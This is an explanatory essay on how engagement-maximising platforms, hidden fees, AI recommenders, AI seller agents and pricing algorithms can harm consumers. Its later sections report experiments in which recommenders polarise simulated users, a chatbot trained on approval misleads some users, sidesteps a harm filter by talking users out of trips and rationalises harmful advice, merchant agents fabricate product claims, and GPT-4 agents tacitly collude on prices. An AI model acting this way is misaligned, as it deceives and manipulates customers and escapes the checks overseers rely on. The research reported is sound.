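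The platform in this model means well but goes wrong because it maximises session length. A platform that cared only about profit and sold advertisements by the item would also maximise session length, so it would make the same choice, p = 10/11. A platform that could charge each user what a visit was worth to her would prefer p = 0, where visits are worth the most. But it would need to know what each visit was worth, which the well-meaning platform does not.

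Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people about how long they meant to stay and comparing their answers with how long they did stay, because in the model the difference is p/(1 − p). Surveys yield far less data than clicks, so the researchers see them mainly as a way to find out when to trust engagement. They also warn against simply minimising regretted time, because it is zero for a user who never opens the app.

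The model understates the harm platforms can do because it assumes that users predict their own behaviour correctly. Under that assumption, a user never loses on average, and the worst a platform can do is leave her no better off. But someone who opens the app expecting p = 0.5 when it is really 0.95 will consume 29 items and end up 9 worse off than if she had stayed away. The model may also overstate harm in some cases, because it always measures welfare by the thoughtful self's preferences, and some people would say that an unplanned hour of silly videos was the best part of their day.

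### Why an honest rival may not win the customers

George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that competition leads firms to exploit profitable human weaknesses. Many economists would instead expect competition to correct such problems, because if one platform wastes its users' time, another could offer to save it. Akerlof and Shiller argue that a profitable weakness doesn't go unexploited for long because some firm will move in, just as a supermarket queue doesn't stay short for long because shoppers join it. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which bakes cinnamon rolls in places such as airports and shopping malls, where the smell reaches people who hadn't planned to eat one. If one bakery chose not to tempt these people, another would do so and take the profit.

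The queue comparison also applies to honest firms. If customers overpay because they have overlooked something, telling them is a profit opportunity that we should expect some firm to take. The economist Carl Shapiro made this argument in 1995 about equipment with overpriced parts and supplies. A manufacturer could charge less for the supplies and more for the machine, explain that the total was lower, and win customers.

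*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) examines whether that works. It uses the example of a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and room service, which are assumed for simplicity to cost the hotel nothing. At first all guests are myopic, meaning they don't think about extras when they book. Competition then drives the advertised price down to $80, because the hotel recovers the other $20 later through the extras.

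A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and warns everyone about Hilton's prices. Guests understand the warning, but an informed guest can stay at Hilton for $80 and avoid the extras, perhaps by taking a taxi instead of parking a car. If she would pay $10 to avoid that inconvenience, Hilton is equivalent to a $90 stay, which is better than paying $100 at Transparent, so she chooses Hilton. Transparent has taught Hilton's customers how to get a better deal from Hilton and has gained no customers itself. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

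A firm gains by hiding the price of extras only if enough of its customers are myopic. Let p̄ be the most a firm can charge for the extras and e the cost to a customer of avoiding them. A hotel that hides the price collects p̄, but only from myopic guests. A hotel that shows the price can collect e from everyone, since informed guests will pay up to e to avoid the trouble. Hotels therefore keep hiding the price when the myopic share exceeds e/p̄, which in this example is 10/20, or one half.

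If 80% of guests are myopic, the room price under perfect competition is $84. Myopic guests pay $104 in total, while informed guests give up the equivalent of $94 in money and effort. If 40% are myopic, hotels advertise the room at $90 and extras at $10, and everyone pays $100.

Under perfect competition, the hotels gain nothing overall from hidden prices, because the money they take from myopic guests goes into cheaper rooms. Myopic guests therefore subsidise careful ones. A hotel that gave up hidden prices would have to advertise $100 against its rivals' $84, and its myopic guests would leave. Competition can thus force firms to adopt a practice that doesn't make the industry more profitable, much as in the race between two firms that automate.

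Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that customers overlook such costs. Over a printer's life, the ink cost about ten times as much as the printer, yet in one study only 3% of owners said they had known the printing cost when they bought the printer. In a British survey, half of respondents said they had no information about their own bank's fees for common services. Customers do learn, and bank customers pay less in such fees the longer they hold an account. But new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new fees.

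Judging by the model, an honest rival can win by informing customers when the trap is expensive to avoid even for people who know about it. If avoiding the hotel's extras cost $18 instead of $10, hotels would keep hiding them only if more than 90% of guests were myopic. An honest rival can also win when the customer is still profitable once she knows the truth. A shop that tells her the $40 kettle will do may sell her that kettle and take a sale from the shop with the $80 one. By contrast, a fund manager who explains that picking stocks rarely beats the market sends his listener to a cheap index fund, which earns little profit for anyone. The rival also has to know about the trap, which is difficult if the other shop's chatbot tells each customer something different.

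AI could make these conditions easier or harder to meet, though Gabaix and Laibson's model predates AI shopping assistants. If an assistant checked fees for everybody, few customers would remain myopic and hiding fees would no longer be profitable. If only careful shoppers used one, it would mainly help them avoid fees. Suppose it cut their cost of avoiding the extras from $10 to $2. Hiding fees could then persist even if just over 10% of guests were myopic, so myopic guests would be less protected than before. AI might also help the hotel tell the two groups apart. Gabaix and Laibson assume that firms would like to turn away informed guests, who cost them money, but usually can't. A hotel that could predict who would overlook the extras might show the $84 room only to those guests.

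Competition can also directly reward firms for exploiting users more. An article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking argues that when firms make their money by tracking and influencing people, more competition pushes them to get better at it. It cites an estimate by the UK competition authority that firms earn around 70% less revenue if they stop using advertising based on people's behaviour while their competitors continue. The estimate measures what targeting is worth to advertisers, though, and some of that value comes from showing people things they want.

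### Products that people use but wish did not exist

In the hotel story somebody is ignorant, but a product can also harm people who fully understand it if it makes life worse for anyone who goes without it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among US college students who used TikTok and Instagram. The experiments had real money at stake, so the students had a reason to answer truthfully.

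The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports results from an experiment with more than 1,000 students. TikTok users were willing to pay $55 on average for four weeks of access, which economists would normally take as a measure of how much good the app does. But users were also willing to pay $24 on average to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus, including themselves. With non-users included, the average rose to $43. The results for Instagram were similar.

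The two answers are consistent if being the only one off TikTok is painful. Relative to a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off on a campus that has it. If she alone gave it up, she would lose another $55, for a total of $79. So she keeps using it while wishing it would go away. When asked why, students most often cited fear of missing out, but they also mentioned entertainment, information and addiction.

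This is an externality, since each user makes abstaining harder for the people around her. It needn't involve manipulation, because the students understood their situation well enough to pay for a way out, and for the same reason informing them wouldn't help. An honest competitor can't easily help them either, because it could offer a better app but couldn't sell them what they would pay for, which is for their friends to stop using the old one.

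A firm can profit from such a trap. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people without its product, and they favour regulating features that mainly penalise people without an account. For example, a platform might let only account holders see an event that half the campus is attending. An AI system that tested features for their effect on sign-ups could identify this feature as useful without any information about why people joined.

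The experiment lasted only four weeks on one campus, and college students may be unusually sensitive to what their friends are doing. A student might also pay for a month's break but object to losing the app for good. The experiment still shows that willingness to pay for a product, like time spent on it, can be a poor guide to whether people are glad it exists.

### Recommenders that change what people want

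All these models keep the customer's tastes fixed. Kleinberg and colleagues note that moreishness differs from addiction because an addictive substance also changes how much a person will want later. A recommender system could gain by causing such a change. Suppose a feed shows a woman 100 posts about politics each week. If the posts come from all sides, she clicks on 30 a week. If they come from one side, she clicks on only 20 in the first week, but she grows to like them and clicks on 50 a week from then on. Over four weeks, the mixed feed gets 120 clicks and the one-sided feed gets 170. Software that maximizes clicks over the month will therefore show her the one-sided feed and change her tastes, while software that maximizes only the first week's clicks will show her the mixed feed.

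Computer scientists first studied this incentive in small simulations. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm's outputs change its later inputs, as when a feed changes its readers. They found that even a short-sighted learner could come to benefit from such changes if an outer loop of training compared several learners and kept the most successful, much as A/B testing does. To counter this, they regularly moved the learners between groups of simulated users, so that a learner didn't benefit from the users it had changed.

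Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh simulated political recommendations in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). Their software learned by trial and error to maximise clicks over a long period. It consistently learned to polarise the simulated users early on, then show them posts that suited their new views, which they clicked on more reliably.

The same incentive appears in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues, who looked for a way to detect it before launch. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences, and compared this with a change they considered safe, such as how preferences would drift without the recommender's influence. In simulation, a recommender penalised for shifting preferences too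 far from the safe change avoided the manipulative strategies and still earned engagement.

In these early simulations, the researchers wrote the rules by which users change. If one-sided posts make simulated people easier to please, a good enough algorithm will learn this, but that doesn't show how easily real people change. The simulations do show that manipulation can arise without anyone asking for it. Later work, such as the experiments by Williams and colleagues, has found a related incentive in chatbots, though there the training changed how the model treated people, not what the people wanted. Testing whether real feeds shift real opinions requires experiments on live platforms.

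Better data also won't settle what a system should aim for when it can influence its users' preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and several co-authors examined different ways of defining that aim. Each definition either left the system some reason to influence people in unwanted ways or made it too cautious to be of much use. If the woman with the political feed has come to love one-sided posts, the feed is a success by her new tastes, but judging it by her old ones rules out any change of mind, including those she would have been glad of. The surveys that could expose a moreish feed would not settle this, since she would probably say she was very satisfied.

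## Simulated markets in which AI agents compete to sell

Developers train most language models to be honest as well as helpful. Researchers therefore cannot safely assume that a model will mislead customers whenever doing so is profitable, as Gabaix and Laibson could with hotels that hide their parking fees. Several research groups have built small markets to test whether models would mislead customers to win a sale. The sellers are mostly AI agents, meaning language models that take actions such as writing listings or buying goods with little human input. The buyers are nearly always software too.

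### Training sellers on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, speeches for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Every prompt included an instruction to stick to the facts. For example, the sales pitch had to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

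Training worked like this:

1. The model wrote two versions of a message about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members, who commented on both versions and each picked one. Their biographies came from a collection of character profiles, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. El and Zou adjusted the model to make the majority's choice more likely. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the 20 comments, so that it could learn why a message had won.

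The first method minimises −log π(m | a), where a is the product, m is the winning pitch and π(m | a) is the probability that the model writes m when given a. The second method adds a similar term for each comment.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained self on 1,024 new items per task. Gains were measured from an even split, so a model that won 56.3% of the audience's choices had gained 6.3 points. To measure harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer fixed questions about each message. It checked the pitches for conduct likely to count as unfair or deceptive, the speeches for populist phrases such as "take back", and the posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. It also checked speeches and posts for numbers that were not in the source. El and Zou call this disinformation, although such a number could be true.

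The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, with the gain in audience choices in brackets.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+0.1) | 1.27% (+0.5) |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6.3) | 2.60% (+5.9) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+2.4) | 7.23% (+3.0) |
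| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+4.2) | 6.41% (+4.9) |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+2.4) | 29.87% (+3.0) |
| Elections: populist language | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+4.2) | 24.97% (+4.9) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+5.4) | 4.79% (+7.5) |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (+2.8) | 5.53% (+2.4) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.4) | 1.86% (+7.5) |
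| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+2.8) | 1.37% (+2.4) |

Harm rose in nine of the ten rows, often from a low base. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose by 189%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Llama's misrepresentation rose by 14%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. This change could be noise, because three runs of the same check on the untrained Llama gave rates from 1.76% to 2.54%. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular.

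In their abstract, El and Zou pair some gains with harms from different models. For sales, they report a gain of 6.3 points alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The Llama model trained only on winners produced the gain, but its misrepresentation rose by just 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from the Llama model that also learned from comments. For elections, they pair Llama's gain with Qwen's harms. Only the social media figures all describe the same trained model.

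False claims can't explain the extra sales either. Llama produced only three more misleading pitches per thousand, far too few to account for its gain of six points, and Qwen's pitches became more misleading while its sales barely moved. Livelier writing may explain most of Llama's gain. The falsehoods look like a by-product, since a model that learns to sound specific and enthusiastic will sometimes invent a detail. One trained model praised a watch case for its soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

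Real people also preferred the trained text. El and Zou showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to 38 paid participants, who chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, nearly the same share as among simulated customers (55.9%). This suggests that a firm can train a model on simulated customers and sell more to real ones. But at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the trained model's 49 descriptions would have been misleading, too few to show whether real customers would believe false claims or punish them.

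The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, misrepresentation again rose by 18% and populist language by 19%. Disinformation in speeches didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

### Learning which users to mislead

El and Zou's models learned to please the majority of an audience. A chatbot can also earn approval by treating some users differently from others. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained in 2024 did this with the 2% of users who rewarded encouragement. Training it for approval produced this behaviour without any competition from rival chatbots.

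A shop could create the same conditions by accident. For example, its chatbot might add insurance to every order and still get good ratings from customers who never read their receipts. Training on those ratings can then teach the chatbot to use this tactic on customers who seem careless, without anyone at the shop noticing.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that a careful company might use. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training, but the therapy chatbot kept most of its harmful behaviour even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did score better on standard safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.

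The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often reduced the harm, and in the booking experiment it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. But the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for a filter to catch, because a friend might ask the same question.

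The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. This written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer, but a company checking it for bad intentions would mostly have found stated intentions to help the user.

### Sellers told both to win and to be honest

Many firms will write instructions for a model they rent rather than train their own. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent instructed to be honest stays honest when it is also under pressure to sell. They built simulated markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each merchant agent saw some of a product's attributes and its rivals' listings, then wrote a listing of its own.

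The researchers showed the merchant only some of the product's attributes, then checked its listing against the full record. Suppose a bottle's record says that it is steel, holds half a litre and is dishwasher-safe, and the merchant sees only the first two facts. If the merchant adds "dishwasher-safe", the guess counts as true, but "leakproof" would count as a fabrication.

Yang and colleagues told the merchants to be honest but also pressed them to win at all costs or to match their rivals. The merchants fabricated 63% to 80% of the attributes they added, depending on the model. Six wordings of the honesty instruction, from a polite request to a checklist, made no reliable difference. A warning about damage to the merchant's reputation helped most. Under pressure to win, it reduced fabrication to 48% with GPT-4.1-mini and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fabrication stayed above 70% with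 the two open models, Gemma and Llama.

The experiment also varied how much the merchants' product ranges overlapped. Merchants with a distinctive product fabricated very little, but fabrication rose sharply when many merchants sold the same things. Because the models stayed the same and only the overlap changed, this is unusually direct evidence that competition is a cause of fabrication.

The rates themselves are a poor guide to real shops. A merchant had to guess if it added anything, because it couldn't see the withheld attributes. A catalogue may also leave out a feature that the product has. All four models were well behind the best ones available in 2026.

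Yang and colleagues also tested whether customer complaints would keep these merchants honest. Complaints lowered a merchant's star rating, and a lower rating reduced its sales. This gave buyers some protection, because fewer of them bought from the worst offenders. But losing sales barely changed what the agents wrote. They became much more honest only when a drop in rating also triggered a short note, which didn't mention honesty but told them to watch their reputation and reconsider whatever might have hurt it. A human shopkeeper would probably connect a falling rating with dishonest listings without being prompted, so the usual argument that customers discipline sellers may be weaker when an agent writes the listings.

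### A market for real tools

Measuring how much false claims harm buyers requires checking whether the goods work. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toolflation* for data tools, which are programs that an AI agent can use to collect information from a website. They took ten popular tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from Apify, an online store. For each website, they wrote 360 questions, each about one field, such as the price or bestseller rank of a particular product.

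Before the market opened, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer each question. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the questions and four tools couldn't answer any. A buyer choosing at random would have succeeded 28% of the time.

Each tool then got a seller agent. The agent saw the vendor's original description, a sample of the tool's real output, all the rival descriptions and how many times buyers had selected each tool in the last round. Its instructions were to get its tool selected more often in the next round, and they included no suggestion to exaggerate and no request to be honest. Buyer agents, either Claude Code or Codex, saw only the descriptions, in random order, and chose a tool for each question. The sellers had 19 chances to rewrite their descriptions.

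Tang and colleagues counted three things in each description:

- A claimed field is one that the description names as something the tool returns. Vague phrases such as "all product data" don't count.
- An unsupported claim is a claimed field that is missing from the sample output the seller saw. This measures honesty.
- An overclaimed field is a claimed field that the tool returns for fewer than half of the products or accounts. This measures accuracy.

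Suppose a seller's description of a tool promises a title, price, star rating and bestseller rank, but a sample output contains only a title and a price. Two of the four claimed fields are then unsupported. If tests show that the tool usually returns star ratings but never bestseller ranks, only one field is overclaimed.

The researchers call growth in the number of claimed fields "toolflation". It happened in all 20 markets, one for each combination of two websites, two buyer agents and five seller models, but its consequences varied greatly. The table shows how often buyers picked a tool that could answer the question, and how often they picked the most capable tool. Ranges cover the two buyer agents, and the best tool's share is averaged across them.

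| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon: buyers' success | Amazon: best tool's share | Instagram: buyers' success | Instagram: best tool's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original vendors | 87–89% | 63% | 74–80% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91–92% | 70% | 78–92% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83–93% | 49% | 89–92% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89–94% | 47% | 90–93% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87–90% | 21% | 75% | 86% |
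| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29–31% | 11% | 40% | 16% |

Under the first four models, the sellers mostly added fields that appeared in their own sample output. Their final descriptions averaged at most 0.8 unsupported claims. The descriptions became less accurate, as overclaimed fields on Amazon rose from 0.4 per description to between 0.9 and 1.6. But they still differed, and the longer lists of fields helped buyers tell the capable tools apart. Tools that could answer almost nothing received at most 18 of the 7,200 choices in any of these markets.

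Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, the final Amazon descriptions contained 4.7 unsupported claims on average. Sellers of poor tools could see which descriptions were winning and copied their wording and lists of fields. In one round, six of the ten Amazon tools opened with the same sentence. With little left to distinguish the tools, buyers chose the first one in the list for 61% to 79% of the questions. The list order was random, so this was close to choosing at random. Averaged over the two buyer agents, success fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

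One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details that couldn't answer any of the questions. Its Gemini seller at first described it accurately, and no buyer picked the tool. By the fourth round the seller was presenting it as a tool for collecting product data, and buyers later selected it up to 53 times in a round. The seller twice returned to a more accurate description, but each time buyers stopped selecting the tool and the seller went back to copying. Under the other four models, with the same tool and instructions, the description was accurate at the end of the experiment and no buyers were selecting the tool.

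Even mild exaggeration moved business between sellers, and it could hurt the seller of the best tool without leaving buyers worse off. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and website, the best tool's share fell by at least ten percentage points. With DeepSeek as the seller model on Amazon, it fell from 63% to 21%, but buyers did as well as before because they chose other capable tools.

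The comparison between models seems reliable. Gemini 3.8 Flash also counted the claims, but a second judge, Claude Opus 5, agreed with at least 97% of its decisions, and the figures for buyers' success don't depend on a judge. Most of the researchers work at Google or Google DeepMind, so favouritism probably doesn't explain why Google's model came last. However, each model ran inside its own vendor's agent software, which may account for part of the difference.

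The simulated market left out most of the ways in which customers normally protect themselves. Buyers remembered nothing from one question to the next, and they saw no reviews, vendor names or differences in price. A real customer would probably stop using a tool after it failed a few times. The experiment shows how badly a market can go wrong when buyers have only the sellers' claims to rely on.

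### A platform that sells the top places

Tang and colleagues listed the tools in random order, but a real marketplace can sell the best positions in the list. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a platform and six sellers that all learn by trial and error how to profit from an AI shopping agent. The platform decides how much payments count in its ranking, and the sellers decide how much to pay and how manipulative to make their descriptions.

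The simulation contains no language model. The shopping agent is an equation that gives each product a score:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

The chance that the agent buys a product is proportional to e raised to the product's score. The score includes bonuses that represent biases other researchers have measured in language models. First place adds 1.30 to the score, and badges and manipulative wording also add to it.

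The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, so it scores −0.012 before bonuses. The worst has a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32, so it scores −0.066, almost the same. If the platform puts the worst product first and the best one fourth, with no other bonuses, the agent is about 3.5 times as likely to buy the worst as the best. Affonso measures the shopper's benefit as quality minus price, so the shopper would gain 0.41 from the best product and lose 0.12 on the worst.

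When only the platform learned, shoppers' benefit fell by 27.0%. When only the sellers learned and the platform ranked products by quality, it rose by 9.6%. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%. Adding the two separate effects would give a fall of 17.4%, so the other 19.7 percentage points came from both learning at once.

This happens because manipulative wording works best in prominent places. If the platform ranks by quality, good products occupy those places, so the wording mostly helps sell them. But a poor product can buy a prominent place if payments decide the ranking, and the wording then helps sell that product instead. The sellers' tactics still helped shoppers when payments counted for two thirds of the ranking, and harmed them only when payments alone decided it.

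Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", because the platform and the sellers come to exploit the same weakness without any agreement. It differs from the better-known worry that rival sellers' pricing algorithms will keep prices high. It would be hard to address under competition law, since each firm is only pursuing its own profit, without communicating with the others.

As a control, Affonso replaced the biased agent with one that judged only quality and price. The extra harm from the combination fell from 19.7 points to 0.7, so its size in practice depends on how strong agents' biases are. When descriptions were informative, Tang and colleagues' buyers picked the first tool in the list only 8% to 25% of the time, where 10% would mean no bias. A fixed bonus that outweighs everything else therefore probably exaggerates the weakness of such agents. But the same buyers relied heavily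 on position when the descriptions looked alike, so a platform might find the top place easiest to sell in a market where sellers have copied one another.

### Why some sellers exaggerated more than others

Competition and a plain sales target can be enough to make agents mislead buyers. El and Zou had to train their models to get modest increases in false claims. Tang and colleagues did no training, yet their Gemini sellers misled buyers on a much larger scale. A firm could get the same result by telling an agent to sell more and showing it what its rivals write.

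Instructions to be honest failed in Yang and colleagues' experiment but worked in a rerun of the tool market. Tang and colleagues added a sentence telling the Gemini sellers to describe only what their tools return. In the later rounds, buyers of Amazon data succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 41% under the original instructions and 30% when the instructions said instead that revenue depended entirely on being selected. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller, buyers succeeded 92% or 93% of the time under all three versions.

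Yang and colleagues' merchants used older models, were told to win, and lacked the facts to write a fuller listing honestly. The tool sellers had a sample of real output and no conflicting instruction. An honesty instruction may work well when a capable model has accurate information and nothing else in the prompt conflicts with it. But firms write the prompts, and a firm selling a poor tool has a reason to leave the honesty instruction out.

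The choice of model mattered at least as much as the instructions. Tang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zheyuan Liu and others in which some models deceived the customers they served and others almost never did. This difference could reassure buyers, since it shows that developers can build agents that compete without lying much. It also gives vendors a reason to compare models. A vendor who tried several with the contact database would see that one made dozens of sales and the others made none, but wouldn't see the buyers' unanswered questions.

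It is unknown whether vendors would drift towards the least honest model, because all ten sellers in each market ran on the same model. A single unrestrained seller among nine restrained ones might win even more business, or it might stand out and be easier to catch. The vendor of the best tool lost most of its customers when the sellers ran on Gemini, so it would have good reason to ask the platform to check every seller's claims.

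None of these experiments measures how often real firms let agents mislead customers. The closest real-world evidence is the descriptions that vendors had published before the experiment began. These contained on average 0.4 overclaimed fields on Amazon and 0.2 on Instagram, and buyers who relied on them usually found a tool that worked. The sample was only twenty popular tools, and it isn't clear whether people or language models wrote the descriptions. But these vendors risked losing their good names and returning customers, while sellers in the simulated market had neither to lose.

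## Prices set by learning algorithms

The AI agents in the simulated tool market could change only their descriptions. Many firms also let software set prices, which can cost customers money even when the product description is true. Sellers' separate programs may learn not to undercut each other, keeping prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion. Several sellers may instead use common pricing software, a single program that sets their prices using data from all of them. A single seller may also use personalised pricing, charging different customers different prices for the same thing. The evidence and the law differ for each practice.

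### Why a price cut may not pay

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them $20. Every day 100 people buy a kettle from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the two if the prices are equal, and nobody will pay more than $40. If both shops charge $40, each earns 50 × $20 = $1,000 a day. If one shop cuts its price to $39, it gets every customer and earns 100 × $19 = $1,900 a day, $900 more than before.

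The next day the other shop cuts its price too, and both end up at $25. Each earns 50 × $5 = $250 a day, which is $750 less than before the first cut. That cut is still profitable overall if prices recover after one day, but not if they stay low for two days or more.

As in the race to automate, a slow rival makes undercutting more attractive. If the other shop took a week to respond, the first would gain $6,300, and prices would have to stay low for nine days to cancel that gain. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes removes most of it. Having more sellers also makes undercutting more attractive. With ten shops, each earns only $200 a day at $40, and one that cuts to $39 gains $1,700 in a day. At $25, each shop would earn $150 a day less than at $40, so prices would have to stay low for twelve days to cancel the gain.

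A program can learn this by trial and error. When it cuts its price, the rival's program responds and profits fall, so it learns not to cut its price. Customers lose money, but this isn't manipulation as defined earlier, because it doesn't depend on their errors or ignorance, and a shopper who understood how the price was set would still have to pay $40.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

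Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that this can happen in a simulated market. Their sellers used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, p), of the long-run profit from charging price p after seeing recent prices s. After each round it updates that estimate:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the new situation)

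Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on later profit. A price cut may raise this round's profit but lead to a price war, where even the highest Q is low. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished a price cut by charging low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones. The result held when sellers had different costs and when the number of sellers changed.

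Few firms could have used these programs without changing them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that Q-learning needs long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit it. A language model needs no such training, so they tested whether GPT-4 would also keep prices high.

Two GPT-4 agents sold similar products for 300 rounds. Each saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next decision. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. The agents could communicate only through prices, and nobody told them that the rival was a program. Each product cost $1 to supply. The competitive price was about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about $1.92.

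The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One included a warning not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the other a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". A manager could easily write either sentence without thinking of collusion. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the warning, and profits came close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the warning also answered that lower prices sell more, so the information in the reminder can't explain the difference.

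Some of the agents' notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether the notes mattered, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with such a warning. The agent then set a substantially higher price. But only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so avoiding them is probably only part of the explanation. The main results also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

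### When AI agents raise prices and when they lower them

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same language model can produce nearly competitive or nearly monopoly prices, depending on how a firm sets it up. Sellers face stronger competition in its main market than in the one with GPT-4, because the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. If we read the paper's prices as dollars, an item costs 10 cents to supply and buyers will pay up to 36 cents.

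Bichler and colleagues label each agent with two letters and a number:

- The first letter is P if the agent names a single price. It is D if the agent gives a probability for each of 21 possible prices, from which software then draws.
- The second letter is R if the agent reads a raw record of recent rounds, and S if it reads a summary of how well each price has done.
- The number is how many rounds pass between the agent's decisions.

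P-R-1 therefore sets one price each round from a raw record, as Fish and colleagues' agents did. D-S-25 reads a summary and revises its probabilities every 25 rounds. In the markets below, P-R-1 also saw its rival's prices, while D-S-25 and D-S-50 didn't. Buyers and sellers divide a surplus of 26 cents per item, the gap between the cost and the most that buyers will pay. The average prices can be calculated from the buyers' shares of this surplus.

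| Who sets the prices | Buyers' share of the surplus | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Two P-R-1 agents | 15% | 32 cents |
| D-S-25 against an older type of learning program | 72–84% | 14–17 cents |
| Two D-S-25 agents, or two D-S-50 agents | 95% | 11 cents |

To find out what caused the difference, the researchers returned to a market with similar but not identical products and changed one feature of P-R-1 at a time. Whether the agent named a price or gave probabilities made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the raw record with a summary, roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, and doing both reduced it further. This makes sense, since an agent that can't see its rival respond to a price cut has less reason to fear the response. The researchers ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely.

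Hiding prices from competing sellers doesn't reliably keep prices low. In one run with identical products, a D-S-1 agent that couldn't see P-R-1's prices learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices. The market price averaged 26 cents in the final rounds, compared with almost 36 cents when the D-S-1 agent could see P-R-1's prices. Adding sellers didn't always lower prices either. In another run, four P-R-1 agents all ended up at the 36-cent ceiling.

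AI agents can also push prices down. Most of the older learning programs eventually compete the price down to nearly 10 cents, but those that learn only from their own profits can take between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to do so. D-S-25 learned much faster and undercut them, so its customers paid less than the slower seller was asking. Late in its 2,000 rounds, it charged less than its rival 57% to 60% of the time, and over the whole run it earned about 71% of the profit.

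A firm facing such slow rivals would therefore gain from adopting an AI agent even if prices fell, which supports the claim that competition encourages firms to deploy AI. But the advantage has limits, since a program that calculated what every possible price would have earned took 71% of the profit from P-R-1.

Once all the sellers have adopted agents, the setup that is best for buyers is the least profitable for sellers. D-S-25 is cheap to run, though, because it calls the language model only once every 25 rounds, and that saving could matter to a shop selling low-value goods.

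### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. No public record shows which stations adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for stations whose pricing patterns suddenly changed. Most of these changes came around the time the software became available. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the study relied on adoption by the brand's headquarters, which depends less on conditions at any one station.

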